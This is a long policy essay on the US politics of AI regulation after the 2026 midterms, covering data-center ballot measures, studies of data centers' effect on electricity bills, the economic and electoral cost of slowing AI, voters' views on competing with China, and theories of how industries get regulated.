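People who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about work are both interested in product liability, a data-center halt, state AI laws and federal testing. Mills reports that at Newsweek's post-election event, Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, went straight from the government's failure to prepare for job losses to arguing for product liability and a federal agency that would evaluate models before release. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, replied in effect that liability could handle some specific harms but not existential risk. Mamo's suggested rules on AI-related layoffs and the tax on replacing workers have the same practical flaw. Someone has to decide when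 AI was the reason for a layoff, and the doubts about Challenger's numbers show how hard that is.

Opposition to federal pre-emption of state AI rules has already brought labor groups and AI safety campaigners together. In spring 2026 more than 40 organizations, led by the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Economic Policy Institute and two others, wrote to Congress asking it to put workers first in any federal AI law. The letter also asked Congress to reject the administration's push to override state rules, according to The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*. The Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns mainly on catastrophic risk, added its name in May.

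The unions want to save state rules on discrimination, privacy and economic security, and this gives modest help in defending the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. Congress could split the unions from safety groups by overriding only the frontier laws. A trade like the one in September's Senate draft could also split them, if safety groups accepted it and the unions refused.

Income support could make governments more willing to halt AI development to prevent a catastrophe, because a resulting recession would lose them fewer votes if people who lost their jobs still had money coming in. If income support halved the electoral damage from the recession in the earlier illustration, a halt would help the government's election prospects once the chance of catastrophe before the election passed 12.5%, rather than 25%.

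Money might not halve that political damage, though. For *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works, supported the study. Only 26% of workers valued their job mainly for its pay and benefits, and a fifth would not give it up even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their salary. Workers who valued their jobs for other reasons also reacted more strongly when they expected AI to harm employment in their industry, and were more likely to conclude that the political system was rigged. Some of them would probably still blame the government for losing their jobs, even if it kept paying them.

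## Electricity prices and data centers

Voters who fear for their jobs have had little to vote against, but they can oppose a data center, which is built in a specific place and usually needs a local council's permission. In November 2026, voters in ten US states voted almost unanimously against data centers. The data center pauses that several new governors promised could slow frontier AI development from about 2028. They would probably reduce catastrophic risk only a little, because they put no requirements on AI models and many will end once it is settled who pays for the electricity.

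### Why AI reached voters as a building

Lundry points out that Americans can vote down a 200-acre data center campus next to their subdivision, though they can't vote down grocery prices. They have more reason to oppose a campus if they expect it to raise their power bill. In a University of Houston poll, 76% of Texas voters thought a new local data center would do so. Electricity bills were already a concern. Utility Dive (2026) reports that residential rates have risen 33% since 2019, although average retail prices across all customers are only 3% higher after inflation. One in five Americans told Consumer Reports that they had cut back on groceries to pay for electricity.

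Data centers also need land and water. Voters in Grove City, Ohio, gave themselves a veto over any development that covers more than 50 acres, draws more than 20 megawatts or uses more than 500,000 gallons of water a day. Residents often see little benefit from data centers. In focus groups that Mills describes, people called them "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works". Scott (2026) reports in *Voters Reject Data Centers At The Ballot Box* that at least 38 states offer incentives for data centers, such as exemptions from tax on equipment. The industry's trade group replies that other capital-intensive industries get similar incentives and that data centers bring jobs and tax revenue.

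Some of the anger is about how the deals were made. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, a conservative AI safety group, told Fox News Digital that companies had used nondisclosure agreements and shell companies to hide projects from residents. People also object more to data centers closer to home. New Jersey voters polled by Stockton University split 40% to 40% on data centers nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town.

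It is hard to say how much of the opposition to data centers is about AI. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thinks that wider anxiety about AI affects how people see the buildings. But voters object to warehouses, quarries and wind farms for some of the same reasons.

### What data centers do to household bills

A new data center can raise or lower its neighbors' bills. Suppose a utility has $1 billion a year in fixed costs, such as power lines, and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it must recover $100 per megawatt-hour. If a data center buys another 2 million megawatt-hours and needs no new equipment, the fixed cost falls to $83 per megawatt-hour. If the utility instead has to spend an extra $300 million a year on lines and power plants to serve the data center, and spreads that cost over all customers, the fixed cost rises to $108. The data center also raises the wholesale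 price of electricity in the short run, because grid operators must use more expensive generators.

Researchers disagree about which effect has been larger so far. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) estimates that a 10% increase in a state's data-center capacity lowered household rates by about 0.4% between 2015 and 2024. Developers may choose states where they expect cheap power, which would make data centers look better for bills than they are. To account for this, the researchers predicted where data centers went from the length of interstate highway that a 1947 plan gave each state. This is only a weak predictor, and highways could have affected electricity prices in other ways. Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which utilities largely fund.

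*Who Pays for Growth?* (Meeks, Pless and colleagues, 2026) compared utilities rather than states and found the opposite. A data center's arrival raised household rates by 2.1% between 2010 and 2024, and by less where the utility made better use of its existing equipment. According to Nordqvist's *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices* (2026), a Harvard and University of Pennsylvania paper also found that data centers raised prices between 2020 and 2025, by $1.70 per megawatt-hour for households and $5.40 for industry. A household that uses 10 megawatt-hours a year, roughly the American average, would pay $17 more annually.

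All three estimates are small compared with a 33% rise. E3, an energy consultancy, notes that Texas and Virginia had some of the largest increases in demand and the smallest increases in rates, while California and New York had the reverse. In California, wildfire costs explain much of the rise.

The past may be a poor guide, though, because spare capacity is running out. *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026) reports that data centers used about 4.5% of US electricity in 2024 and could use 9.5% to 15% by 2030. Bot Mutiny's *Cornell Study* (2026) reports that two Cornell researchers, Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, estimated that data center growth led to $8.25 billion in costs on four large US grids in 2025, and that data centers paid only 38% of that. The rest fell largely on residents, and CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers* (2026)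 adds that lower-income, rural households bore a disproportionate share.

Texas may see much larger increases. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models 371 announced projects there, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In the main case, household costs rose by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $164 a year for the same household. Wholesale prices caused about two-thirds of the increase. Letting developers build gas plants near the data centers cut the increase to 0.92 cents, while exempting data centers from sharing transmission costs raised it to 1.87 cents. Announced projects often fall through, so the real increase could be smaller.

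Voters who blamed data centers for their existing bills were mostly wrong, but it was reasonable to fear that data centers would raise future bills. Pausing construction would therefore do little to lower current bills.

### The local votes of 3 November 2026

On 3 November, the side against development won 40 of the 41 local contests about data centers counted by Ballotpedia, a nonprofit that tracks elections (Bonatesta, 2026, *Voters favored limiting data center development*).

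| Type of measure | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, often only on large sites | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules where there were none | 2 | Approved |
| Public vote required for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantee from developers seeking tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
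| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Rejected |
| Rezoning of land for data centers | 4 | Rejected |
| Data centers as a permitted use of an area | 1 | Rejected |
| Terms of a deal with a developer | 1 | Rejected |
| Review before large industrial projects | 1 | Rejected |

The last row, Harwood, North Dakota, is the exception. About 75% of 430 voters there rejected a rule that would have required an independent review and a public hearing. The rule's text did not mention data centers.

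Most results strongly favored restriction. Lundry, whose tracker divides the measures differently and counts 47, puts the median vote for restriction at about 77%. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed over the summer. Ten advisory questions on whether people wanted data centers averaged 81% against them, but five rules on process that did not name data centers averaged only 51% for the restrictive side.

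Persily saw little difference between Republican and Democratic areas in the votes on data center restrictions. Usually Republican Morgan County, Illinois, voted 88% for restriction. Alhambra, in heavily Democratic Los Angeles County, voted 83% to lock in its ban. Most Republicans in the CBS exit poll also opposed a data center in their community.

Elected officials differ more by party than voters do. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) classified half of the newly elected Democratic governors as supporting a ban or moratorium, compared with 8% of the Republicans (one governor, Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire). Nearly all the rest supported some regulation.

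The local votes are weaker evidence of national opinion than 40 out of 41 suggests. Only about 260,000 people voted on the measures, and most lived in places where someone had already organized against a project. According to the September count in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026), residents' petitions put 31 of 38 measures on the ballot. Backers of the one attempt at a statewide vote, an Ohio amendment to ban data centers above 25 megawatts, failed to collect the required 413,487 signatures in time and are now aiming for 2027.

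### The statewide races

Data centers were most prominent in Ohio's Senate race. Sherrod Brown ran ads calling Jon Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Amy Acton, the Democrat who won the governorship, proposed a moratorium on data centers until they use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own power.

In Texas, Gina Hinojosa beat Governor Greg Abbott after promising to halt data center approvals until the legislature passed new protections. *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Abbott had already paused new grid approvals and state permits in August, so both candidates supported a pause, though Hinojosa's was stricter. In Georgia, Keisha Lance Bottoms won the governorship after promising to temporarily stop new projects. Thomas adds that Democrats will hold three of the five seats on the commission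 that decides how the state's main utility deals with data centers.

The best attempt to estimate how much data centers affected these results is by Humans First, which compared voting in 1,540 counties across 16 states. Scott reports that strongly Republican counties with large data-center projects moved 2.2 points further toward Democrats than similar counties without them. With controls for factors such as population and recent voting, the gap seems to have been about 0.75 points. The Republican vote fell in these counties while the Democratic vote hardly moved, so many of the voters Republicans lost may have stayed home rather than switched parties.

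Humans First had toured the country campaigning against data centers, and it calls its result an association rather than proof of a cause. Even the larger figure, applied to all of Ohio, would account for less than half of Brown's five-point margin. That figure is also close to the 1.6 points calculated earlier for a national electorate in which 3% base their vote on data centers. The comparison would miss any effect of Brown's ads on people who live far from a site, so the true figure for Ohio could be higher.

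According to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, led by twelve points in the early count, and one of his main themes was Elon Musk's spending on the Republican. Democrats also gained a net 262 state legislative seats nationwide. With a swing that large, Hinojosa could have won without mentioning data centers. I'd put the issue's effect at a point or two in the states where candidates pushed it hardest, enough to matter in a close race but not in these.

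Merchant objects that people who play down the issue are often protecting the AI industry, and that voters can link data centers with inequality and billionaires' political spending. That is fair, but it makes data centers one part of a broader grievance and doesn't show that they changed many votes.

### From power bills to frontier AI

Pressure over electricity bills could help efforts to reduce catastrophic AI risk, either politically, if the people elected in 2026 go on to pass frontier AI regulation, or directly, if building fewer data centers slows progress toward dangerous models.

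In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a strong frontier law in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. Hashim's reasons are the size of the Democratic majorities, the poor results of the industry's super PACs and the pressure on Trump to change course. None of these depends on data centers, and Hashim says that AI decided few votes outside some local contests. If such a law passes, an election about the cost of living will have helped frontier regulation mainly by changing who holds office, which could be good for safety but would not be reinforcement.

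The direct effect of data center limits on AI development is easier to trace. Developers need computing power to run many smaller experiments before training a model, to train it, and to serve customers afterward. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) notes that the largest proposed sites are for AI, so limits on construction could reduce AI capacity substantially. A developer with too little computing power would have to train smaller models, run fewer experiments or turn customers away.

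Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs told investors the morning after the election to expect short moratoria "potentially affecting about 45% of planned US data center capacity expansion". Thomas, using a project tracker, puts the share at 41%, or 158.6 gigawatts in nine states, more than half of it in Texas.

The pledges would likely prevent much less capacity than they affect. They cover new construction, and Thomas counts 56.7 gigawatts already under construction nationwide. The governors promised pauses only until new rules are ready, and Republicans still control the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026) reports that companies have already started building roughly three-quarters of the capacity due in the top 20 states in 2027. The capacity at risk is due in 2028, when the paper projects that the US will add 62.2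 gigawatts, most of which companies have not started building.

If the pauses delayed 45% of the 2028 additions by a year, the country would still add about 34 gigawatts, roughly what those 20 states expect to add in 2027. Computing power would keep growing, but no faster than the year before.

### Whether a moratorium makes anyone safer

Local bans have been easy to avoid because companies can build elsewhere. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* puts the capacity held up by the bans at 2.3 gigawatts, compared with 38 gigawatts due in 2027. State pauses are harder to avoid, because a new site needs land, permits and a power connection, and the states with pauses include the largest market. Moving abroad isn't always simple either, as Korolov (2026) describes moratoriums in numerous jurisdictions around the world in *Data center energy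 constraints and moratoriums are mounting*. It could also increase the danger, because a hostile government may find it easier to steal model weights from a site abroad.

A moratorium also doesn't require any model to be tested. It treats a data center for hospital records the same as one for training a system that could help design a pathogen, and it leaves existing models running. Bans that apply only above a certain size target the risk a little better, since frontier developers want the largest sites. Many of the local measures set the limit at 25 megawatts. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, so a site just under the limit could run about 18,000 of them. At full speed, they would reach the 10^26 operations that trigger the state frontier laws in about 65 days. The ban would therefore hinder the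 largest training runs but still allow some models that legislators thought dangerous enough to regulate.

Supporters of a pause can reply that it would give researchers time to test models and legislators time to write laws. I find this persuasive only for a long pause with safety conditions, like the one Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed. Acton's conditions are about labor and electricity, so a developer could meet all of them and then train any model it liked.

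The remaining worry is that voters who win on data centers will ask for nothing more. Companies could satisfy them by paying to keep their electricity bills down. Watten and colleagues note that seven large technology companies signed a White House pledge in March 2026 to protect ratepayers. If companies keep such promises, voters' anger over bills could fade while AI models remain just as dangerous.

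The anger seems to go beyond bills. Mills reports that when the polling firm Cygnal asked after the election which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers. Humans First shows that a safety group can also use data centers to recruit people. Since a pause won't noticeably lower anyone's bill, many voters may stay dissatisfied, but they could just as easily demand cheaper power as safer models.

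A freeze of several years in Texas and the other large markets would probably provide some extra time to address catastrophic risk, but a one-year pause that ends in a rule about grid costs would provide almost none.

### Britain, Ireland and continental Europe

European disputes over data centers are older than American ones, and officials rather than voters have usually settled them. In Ireland, the most extreme case, data centers used about a fifth of metered electricity in 2023, several times the American share, and the grid operator had by then largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. In late 2025 the energy regulator opened the way to new connections for sites that bring their own generating capacity, a condition much like Acton's.

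Amsterdam paused new data centers in 2019 because of the land and power they used. The clearest European parallel to the American votes is in Zeewolde, a Dutch town where Meta planned a very large data center. A local party that opposed it came first in the council elections of March 2022, and Meta dropped the plan that summer. The Dutch government restricted very large data centers in most of the country.

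The British government, by contrast, classed data centers as critical national infrastructure in 2024, and ministers have approved projects that local councils refused. Great Britain also has a single wholesale electricity price, so people near a data center don't pay a higher one than people hundreds of miles away. This removes one of the strongest reasons for local opposition, though people still object to building on green land.

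The Dutch and Irish restrictions began before ChatGPT existed or soon after it appeared, when hardly anyone connected data centers with dangerous AI. People can evidently oppose data centers without fearing AI, and their opposition did not grow into a campaign for frontier regulation in either country. The rules that now bind frontier developers there came from the European Union through a separate process. American voters have heard far more about AI than the Dutch had in 2019, so opposition to data centers is more likely to build support for frontier regulation in the United States, but the European cases give little reason to expect this to happen by itself.

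## Growth, markets and competition with China

Limits on data centers also hold back one of the largest investment booms in American history, and voters tend to punish governments when the economy is weak. Voters would notice lost growth but not a disaster that regulation prevented, which gives governments a reason to leave AI alone. This reason is weaker than investors' reaction to the midterms suggested. The AI boom has raised US GDP by only about 0.6%, and its sudden end would probably cut growth by about half a percentage point in the first year.

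### Why the last year counts most

Retrospective voting, or judging a government by recent conditions, is a reasonable shortcut. A voter who can't assess economic policy can still ask whether the country got richer under the people in charge. But it works only if the voter considers the whole term. Suppose the economy grows by 3%, 3%, 3% and then 1% under one president, and by 1%, 1%, 1% and then 3% under the next. The economy grew much more under the first, but voters who look only at the final year will prefer the second.

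American voters largely behave this way. Healy and Lenz (2014), in *Substituting the End for the Whole*, found through surveys and experiments that people mean to judge presidents on growth over the whole term but seldom know that figure, so they use the recent economy instead. When given the cumulative figure, participants stopped giving the election year extra weight. According to ScienceBlog's *Presidential voters' myopia on the U.S. economy*, voters consider a period of about six months. Lenz (2014), in *Voters Focus on Election Year Economic Growth*, compares the result to choosing a president largely by coin toss.

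Politicians can take advantage of this. In 1971 and 1972, President Richard Nixon pressed Federal Reserve chair Arthur Burns for policies that would speed up the economy. Nixon won re-election in a landslide, and critics later blamed those policies for high inflation.

A slowdown in AI would do the opposite and bring its costs first. Companies would cancel orders and lay off builders within months, while the benefit would be avoiding a catastrophe that might never have happened. If the slowdown came early in a term, the loss would no longer affect many voters' choices by election day. An incumbent who cared only about re-election would therefore slow AI just after an election or not at all.

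The economy may affect votes less than it once did. *Maybe It's Not the Economy, Stupid?*, from The New Republic, describes how the "misery index", which adds unemployment to inflation, fell from 12.6 in June 2022 to 6.7 in August 2024. Voters still trusted Donald Trump far more than President Joe Biden on the economy. A blog post, *update on effects of economy on political attitudes and behavior* (2025), also argues that economic conditions affect how people view the economy only indirectly. If so, a small loss of growth might lose a government few votes, though news coverage of a crash could lose it more than the crash itself warranted.

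### What the AI boom adds to the economy

The first widely quoted figure came from the Harvard economist Jason Furman, who calculated that US growth in the first half of 2025 would have been 0.1% at an annual rate without investment in data centers and information-processing technology (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*). A politician could easily have concluded that only AI was keeping the country out of a recession.

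Furman's newer estimate is much less dramatic. His 2025 calculation left out one kind of spending and kept everything else the same. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) instead uses the Federal Reserve's large economic model, which allows for imports and changes in interest rates.

US spending on data centers and the equipment inside them has reached about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, which is 1.3 percentage points above its earlier trend. About 1 point of the increase went to imported equipment, which doesn't add to US GDP, so the buildout alone has raised GDP by about 0.3%. The accompanying stock market boom made shareholders richer, and they spent more. Together, the buildout and the boom have raised GDP by about 0.6%, or roughly $200 billion a year ($600 per American). They have also lowered the unemployment rate by about 0.3 points, equivalent to about half a million jobs.

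Because the model is roughly symmetric, Furman can also estimate what would happen if the boom and its stock gains vanished. Growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter of a point lower in the second, far from a recession. Furman warns that this is one model, not a definitive answer. It also leaves out productivity gains, although Federal Reserve staff found those to be small so far (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*).

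The economy could become more dependent on AI. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh's projection that the AI buildout will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, an average of about 3.6% of GDP a year. A government that expects to need a slowdown therefore has some reason to act before the boom grows.

### Who owns the shares

US households held $74 trillion of shares in the second quarter of 2026, including those held through mutual funds and pension plans with individual investment accounts. Peck and Phillips (2026), in *AI wealth effect*, report that this was almost $11 trillion more than a quarter earlier. Krishna Guha, an economist at the investment bank Evercore ISI, told them that half of consumption growth now comes from people spending more because their wealth has risen.

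The richest 1% hold 51% of shares and mutual funds, and the poorer half of the country holds less than 1%. Beren (2026), in *Fewer Families Own Stocks Directly*, reports that only 19% of families owned individual shares in 2025, with a typical holding of $30,000. More people are exposed to the stock market through pension accounts.

On 5 November 2026 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell 4.4%. If every household's shares fell by the same percentage, Americans lost about $3.3 trillion on paper that day. A family with $30,000 of shares lost about $1,300. Households in the poorer half lost less than $500 on average, though counting pension accounts would raise that a little. Peck and Phillips cite Federal Reserve research finding that people spend about a penny more for each extra dollar of stock wealth. If they cut back at the same rate, a permanent loss of $3.3 trillion would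 reduce spending by about $33 billion, or 0.1% of GDP.

### The fall in technology shares after the midterms

AI shares began falling the day after the election, even as the wider market rose. The next day, 5 November, the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite index fell 5.5% in its worst day since April 2025. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost 9%, and its rival AMD lost 17%. The 100 largest companies on the Nasdaq lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026).

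Analysts mostly blamed the selloff in tech stocks on the threat to data centers. Michael O'Rourke, a strategist at JonesTrading, pointed to the governorships Democrats had won, and the bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the capacity due in 2028 at risk. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, a usually bullish analyst, now expected growth in the industry's investment to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. Ives thought companies would drop at least a tenth of their planned AI data centers but still invest more than $1 trillion in 2027. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every large cloud company was now considering whether to build outside the United States.

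The election was only part of the cause of the fall. The Nasdaq Composite had already dropped about 7% from its 6 October record before 5 November, and by the close that day it was almost 12% below the record. Investors had been worrying for weeks about high interest rates and whether the spending would pay off. They were particularly nervous about companies such as CoreWeave, which borrows heavily to build data centers. After the fall, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 12.7% of the debt's value a year. A wave of defaults by such companies could hurt the economy more than Furman's model implies.

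By 11 November the S&P 500 had recovered nearly all of the loss (Choe, *AI stocks rebound as Wall Street rallies, Nasdaq gains 1.6%*, 2026). Shares fell again later in the month. The Nasdaq 100 ended November down 4.6% but still up more than 7% for the year (trend.at, *Wall Street setzt Erholung fort*, 2026).

The fall in AI stocks is a poor guide to what frontier regulation would cost, because the analysts were worried about land, permits and power, and none of them cited safety testing or audits. It does show how quickly a politician could be blamed, since investors sold before any of the new governors had taken office. *AI stocks rally after post-midterm rout; Trump doubles down on data centers* (Mollman, 2026) reports that President Trump defended the data-center boom as shares began to recover.

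### The electoral cost of a slowdown

Furman's figures allow a rough estimate of the incentive. If a government slowed AI so sharply that the whole boom ended, along with the stock gains, the harm to the president's party in the November 2028 presidential election would depend on when the slowdown began.

| Slowdown begins | Growth lost in 2027 | Growth lost in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2027 | 0.5 points | 0.25 points |
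| January 2028 | None | 0.5 points |
| January 2029 | None | None |

Suppose, for illustration, that each point of growth lost in the election year loses the party 2 points of the vote. Starting the slowdown in January 2027 would then lose it half a point of the vote, and starting a year later would lose it a full point. If a catastrophe would lose it 20 points, as in the earlier illustration, slowing AI would win votes once the chance of a catastrophe before the election passed 2.5% with the earlier start or 5% with the later one. The threshold was 25% when a halt caused a recession that lost the party 5 points.

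Slowing AI could cost even less for other reasons. Furman notes that the economy is already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target, so the boom has helped raise interest rates and hold back housing. Carollo and colleagues add that data centers have pushed up the price of inputs such as memory chips. Voters in 2026 were angrier about prices than about unemployment, and a slowdown might bring them slightly cheaper loans. The largest economic cost of slowing AI could be inventions and productivity gains that arrive years late, but voters would find those as hard to notice as a disaster avoided.

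However, half a million lost jobs would be more than three times the number of job cuts that employers blamed on AI in the first eleven months of 2026, and those workers would know which policy was responsible. Most frontier regulation would not cause job losses like these, because a developer can pay for an audit and carry on building.

All of these numbers are for the United States. The British government and the European Union also want growth from AI, but fewer of the companies that depend on the boom are based in Britain or the EU.

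### Whether voters would give up the lead over China

Trump and other opponents of strict AI rules often argue that such rules would let China take the lead. The polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about this trade-off on 3–7 April 2026. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead. Republicans were less supportive than Democrats, but more of them supported regulation than opposed it. An earlier Change Research survey, of 2,299 voters in March 2025, also found a majority for stricter rules at the expense of American companies' competitiveness.

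Swartz gives no percentages, so the majority in April could have been narrow. In the Napolitan News Service's poll, which also mentioned China, fewer than half chose light regulation as the bigger risk. Quinnipiac's much larger majority for safety came from a question that mentioned no rival country.

Most people in the March 2025 survey also supported maintaining America's lead and slowing China's progress, so a candidate who voted for strict rules could be attacked for putting that lead at risk. The attack would be much easier to make if a Chinese model beat every American one, because voters could see that America had lost its lead. An agreement that slowed both countries would remove most of this problem, which may be one reason the Program for Public Consultation found so much support for an international treaty.

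None of these questions includes a dollar cost, so respondents can't picture what they would lose from slower development or from losing "the lead". The closest evidence is the experiment by Gilens and colleagues in which respondents accepted higher taxes for disaster prevention. A pollster could use Furman's estimate to ask whether people would accept a national income $600 lower per person to reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Support for safety might hold at that amount but fall sharply if the figure were $6,000.

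### A boom that few people feel

A government may get little credit for protecting the boom, because many voters gain little from it. Peck and Phillips report that lower-income households were struggling with falling real wages and rising gas prices while the stock market set records. Republicans lost both chambers of Congress in November even though the S&P 500 had risen almost 12% by the start of October.

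In *What the AI boom is doing for Americans*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) rejects the view that the boom benefits only oligarchs. He recalls that the economist Paul Krugman predicted in 1998 that the internet would matter no more than the fax machine, and cites later studies that found it brought households large gains. AI could bring similar gains. But a slowdown would leave people with the AI tools they already have, so most of these gains would not be at stake on election day.

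The Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026) reports that median family income rose 7% after inflation, while a growing group of families showed signs of financial stress. The survey predates the biggest gains in share prices and does not link the rise in incomes to AI.

The counterargument is stronger against politicians who defend the boom by pointing to GDP or share prices than against those who warn of layoffs, because people who gained nothing from a boom can still lose their jobs when it ends.

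### When the companies ask for a slower pace

By the autumn of 2026, leaders of several frontier companies were asking for a slower pace. They wanted a law because a company that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. If every company has to slow down, each keeps roughly its place.

When AI companies ask for a rule that would slow them down, politicians can support it at less political risk. An opponent can hardly accuse a president of stifling an industry that asked for the rule, and investors may panic less over a slowdown that the companies planned for. But the request would not protect a politician from the anger of laid-off builders or from the charge of helping China.

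Critics call these proposals self-serving because the rules could keep out competitors. If every developer needed a $5 million safety audit, for example, it would cost 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year and 0.05% for one that earns $10 billion. JD Vance, now vice president, warned as a senator that premature regulation could protect established companies from competition, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). A pause on the largest models could also help a company in second place catch up. Existing state laws reduce the burden on smaller competitors by reserving their heaviest duties for the largest companies.

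Companies can also make promises to avoid a law. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an accord with AI executives on "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. Franzen cites a report that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, started the discussions and circulated language that ended up in the text. The accord emphasized company-run safeguards, outside audits and board oversight. It left room for later legislation but created no regulator.

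A company's self-serving proposal can still reduce catastrophic risk, since a company that wants protection from rivals may also be right about the danger. The proposal's details matter more than its motive, above all whether officials could stop that company from releasing a dangerous model. Under the September accord, officials would have to rely on the company to keep its word.

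## What elections did to the regulation of earlier technologies

The White House accord of September 2026 followed an old pattern, in which an industry and a government settle the rules while most voters are focused on other issues. Usually, only a disaster or scandal has broken this pattern. Such events led to strict laws on medicines and banking in the United States and on nuclear power in Germany, but US social media companies went through several scandals and still avoided a comprehensive federal law. Worries about the cost of living mattered less than the crowding-out argument implies, though they led to one safety law and helped defeat another measure.

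### Who pays and who benefits

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought that the politics of a rule depend on how its costs and benefits are spread. He developed the idea from the origins of the main US regulatory agencies, according to Paul Quirk, a research assistant who had summarized those origins, in The Regulatory Review's *Jim Wilson* (2012). Costs and benefits can each fall on a small group or on nearly everyone, which gives four kinds of politics. DeLong (1982) lists their names in *Models of Regulation*, and AI policy now has an example of each.

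| | A small group benefits | Nearly everyone benefits |
|---|---|---|
| A small group pays | Interest-group politics: a union say over workplace AI | Entrepreneurial politics: safety audits for frontier developers |
| Nearly everyone pays | Client politics: tax exemptions for data centers | Majoritarian politics: a long halt to AI development |

Current frontier AI regulation is an example of entrepreneurial politics. A handful of companies bear the costs, and everyone else becomes slightly safer without noticing. The GW Regulatory Studies Center explains that the companies have strong reasons to hire lobbyists, while voters have little reason to learn about a policy proposal. Such laws tend to pass only when someone, the "entrepreneur", organizes the public.

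The classification depends on what the law does. A halt that caused a recession would spread the costs over the whole population. A licensing rule that mainly kept out smaller rivals would be closer to client politics. Critics suspect large AI companies of seeking this kind of rule when they ask for regulation.

Wilson's scheme has two gaps that matter for AI. According to DeLong, the legal scholar Peter Schuck asked what happens when nobody knows who will bear the costs and who will benefit. Legislators who disagree widely about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe will also disagree widely about the benefit of an audit. Quirk adds that the scheme leaves out whether an issue divides liberals from conservatives, which can decide whether a bill passes, whoever bears its costs.

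### Quiet politics and focusing events

Business has more influence over regulation when few people are paying attention. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper called this "quiet politics" in a 2011 book on the rules for corporate takeovers. Glenn Morgan and Christian Ibsen quote the book's central claim in *Quiet Politics and the power of business* (2021): "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Most regulation is made on technical subjects that reporters ignore, where officials rely on the companies' own experts and often appoint them to the committees that draft the rules.

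According to American Affairs, Mark Smith studied more than two thousand issues on which the US Chamber of Commerce took a position. The Chamber usually lost unless public opinion was on its side, because the issues that unite business are often ones that voters notice.

Culpepper (2021) argues in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that quiet politics has become harder for business as voters have lost respect for experts and elites. But large companies increasingly lobby for themselves, and governments that depend on an industry for growth still protect it. Irish governments of different parties protected American technology companies in good and bad economic times. Hungary's populist government taxed foreign banks heavily while continuing to make deals with German carmakers. Public anger at one kind of company may not affect another, even in the same country. American politicians could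 similarly be strict with data-center builders and lenient with developers of frontier models.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible disaster or scandal that puts a problem on the political agenda. In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that their effects differed. Public outrage over the 1989 Exxon Valdez oil spill ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over spill cleanups. The 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident had less effect, according to Birkland, because its damage was hard to see and politicians had already taken sides on nuclear power. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes three things that must come together for attention to lead to new policy: a problem that the public thinks government can solve, a workable proposal, and a favorable political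 moment, such as a change of leadership.

In an interview with Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that corporate scandals, like disasters, can increase public support for regulation. Over almost a decade they surveyed nearly 70,000 people, some of whom read real news stories about corporate wrongdoing. Reading these stories consistently increased support for regulating companies, across several industries and countries. To Lee's surprise, stories about individual victims raised support no more than plain accounts of what the company had done.

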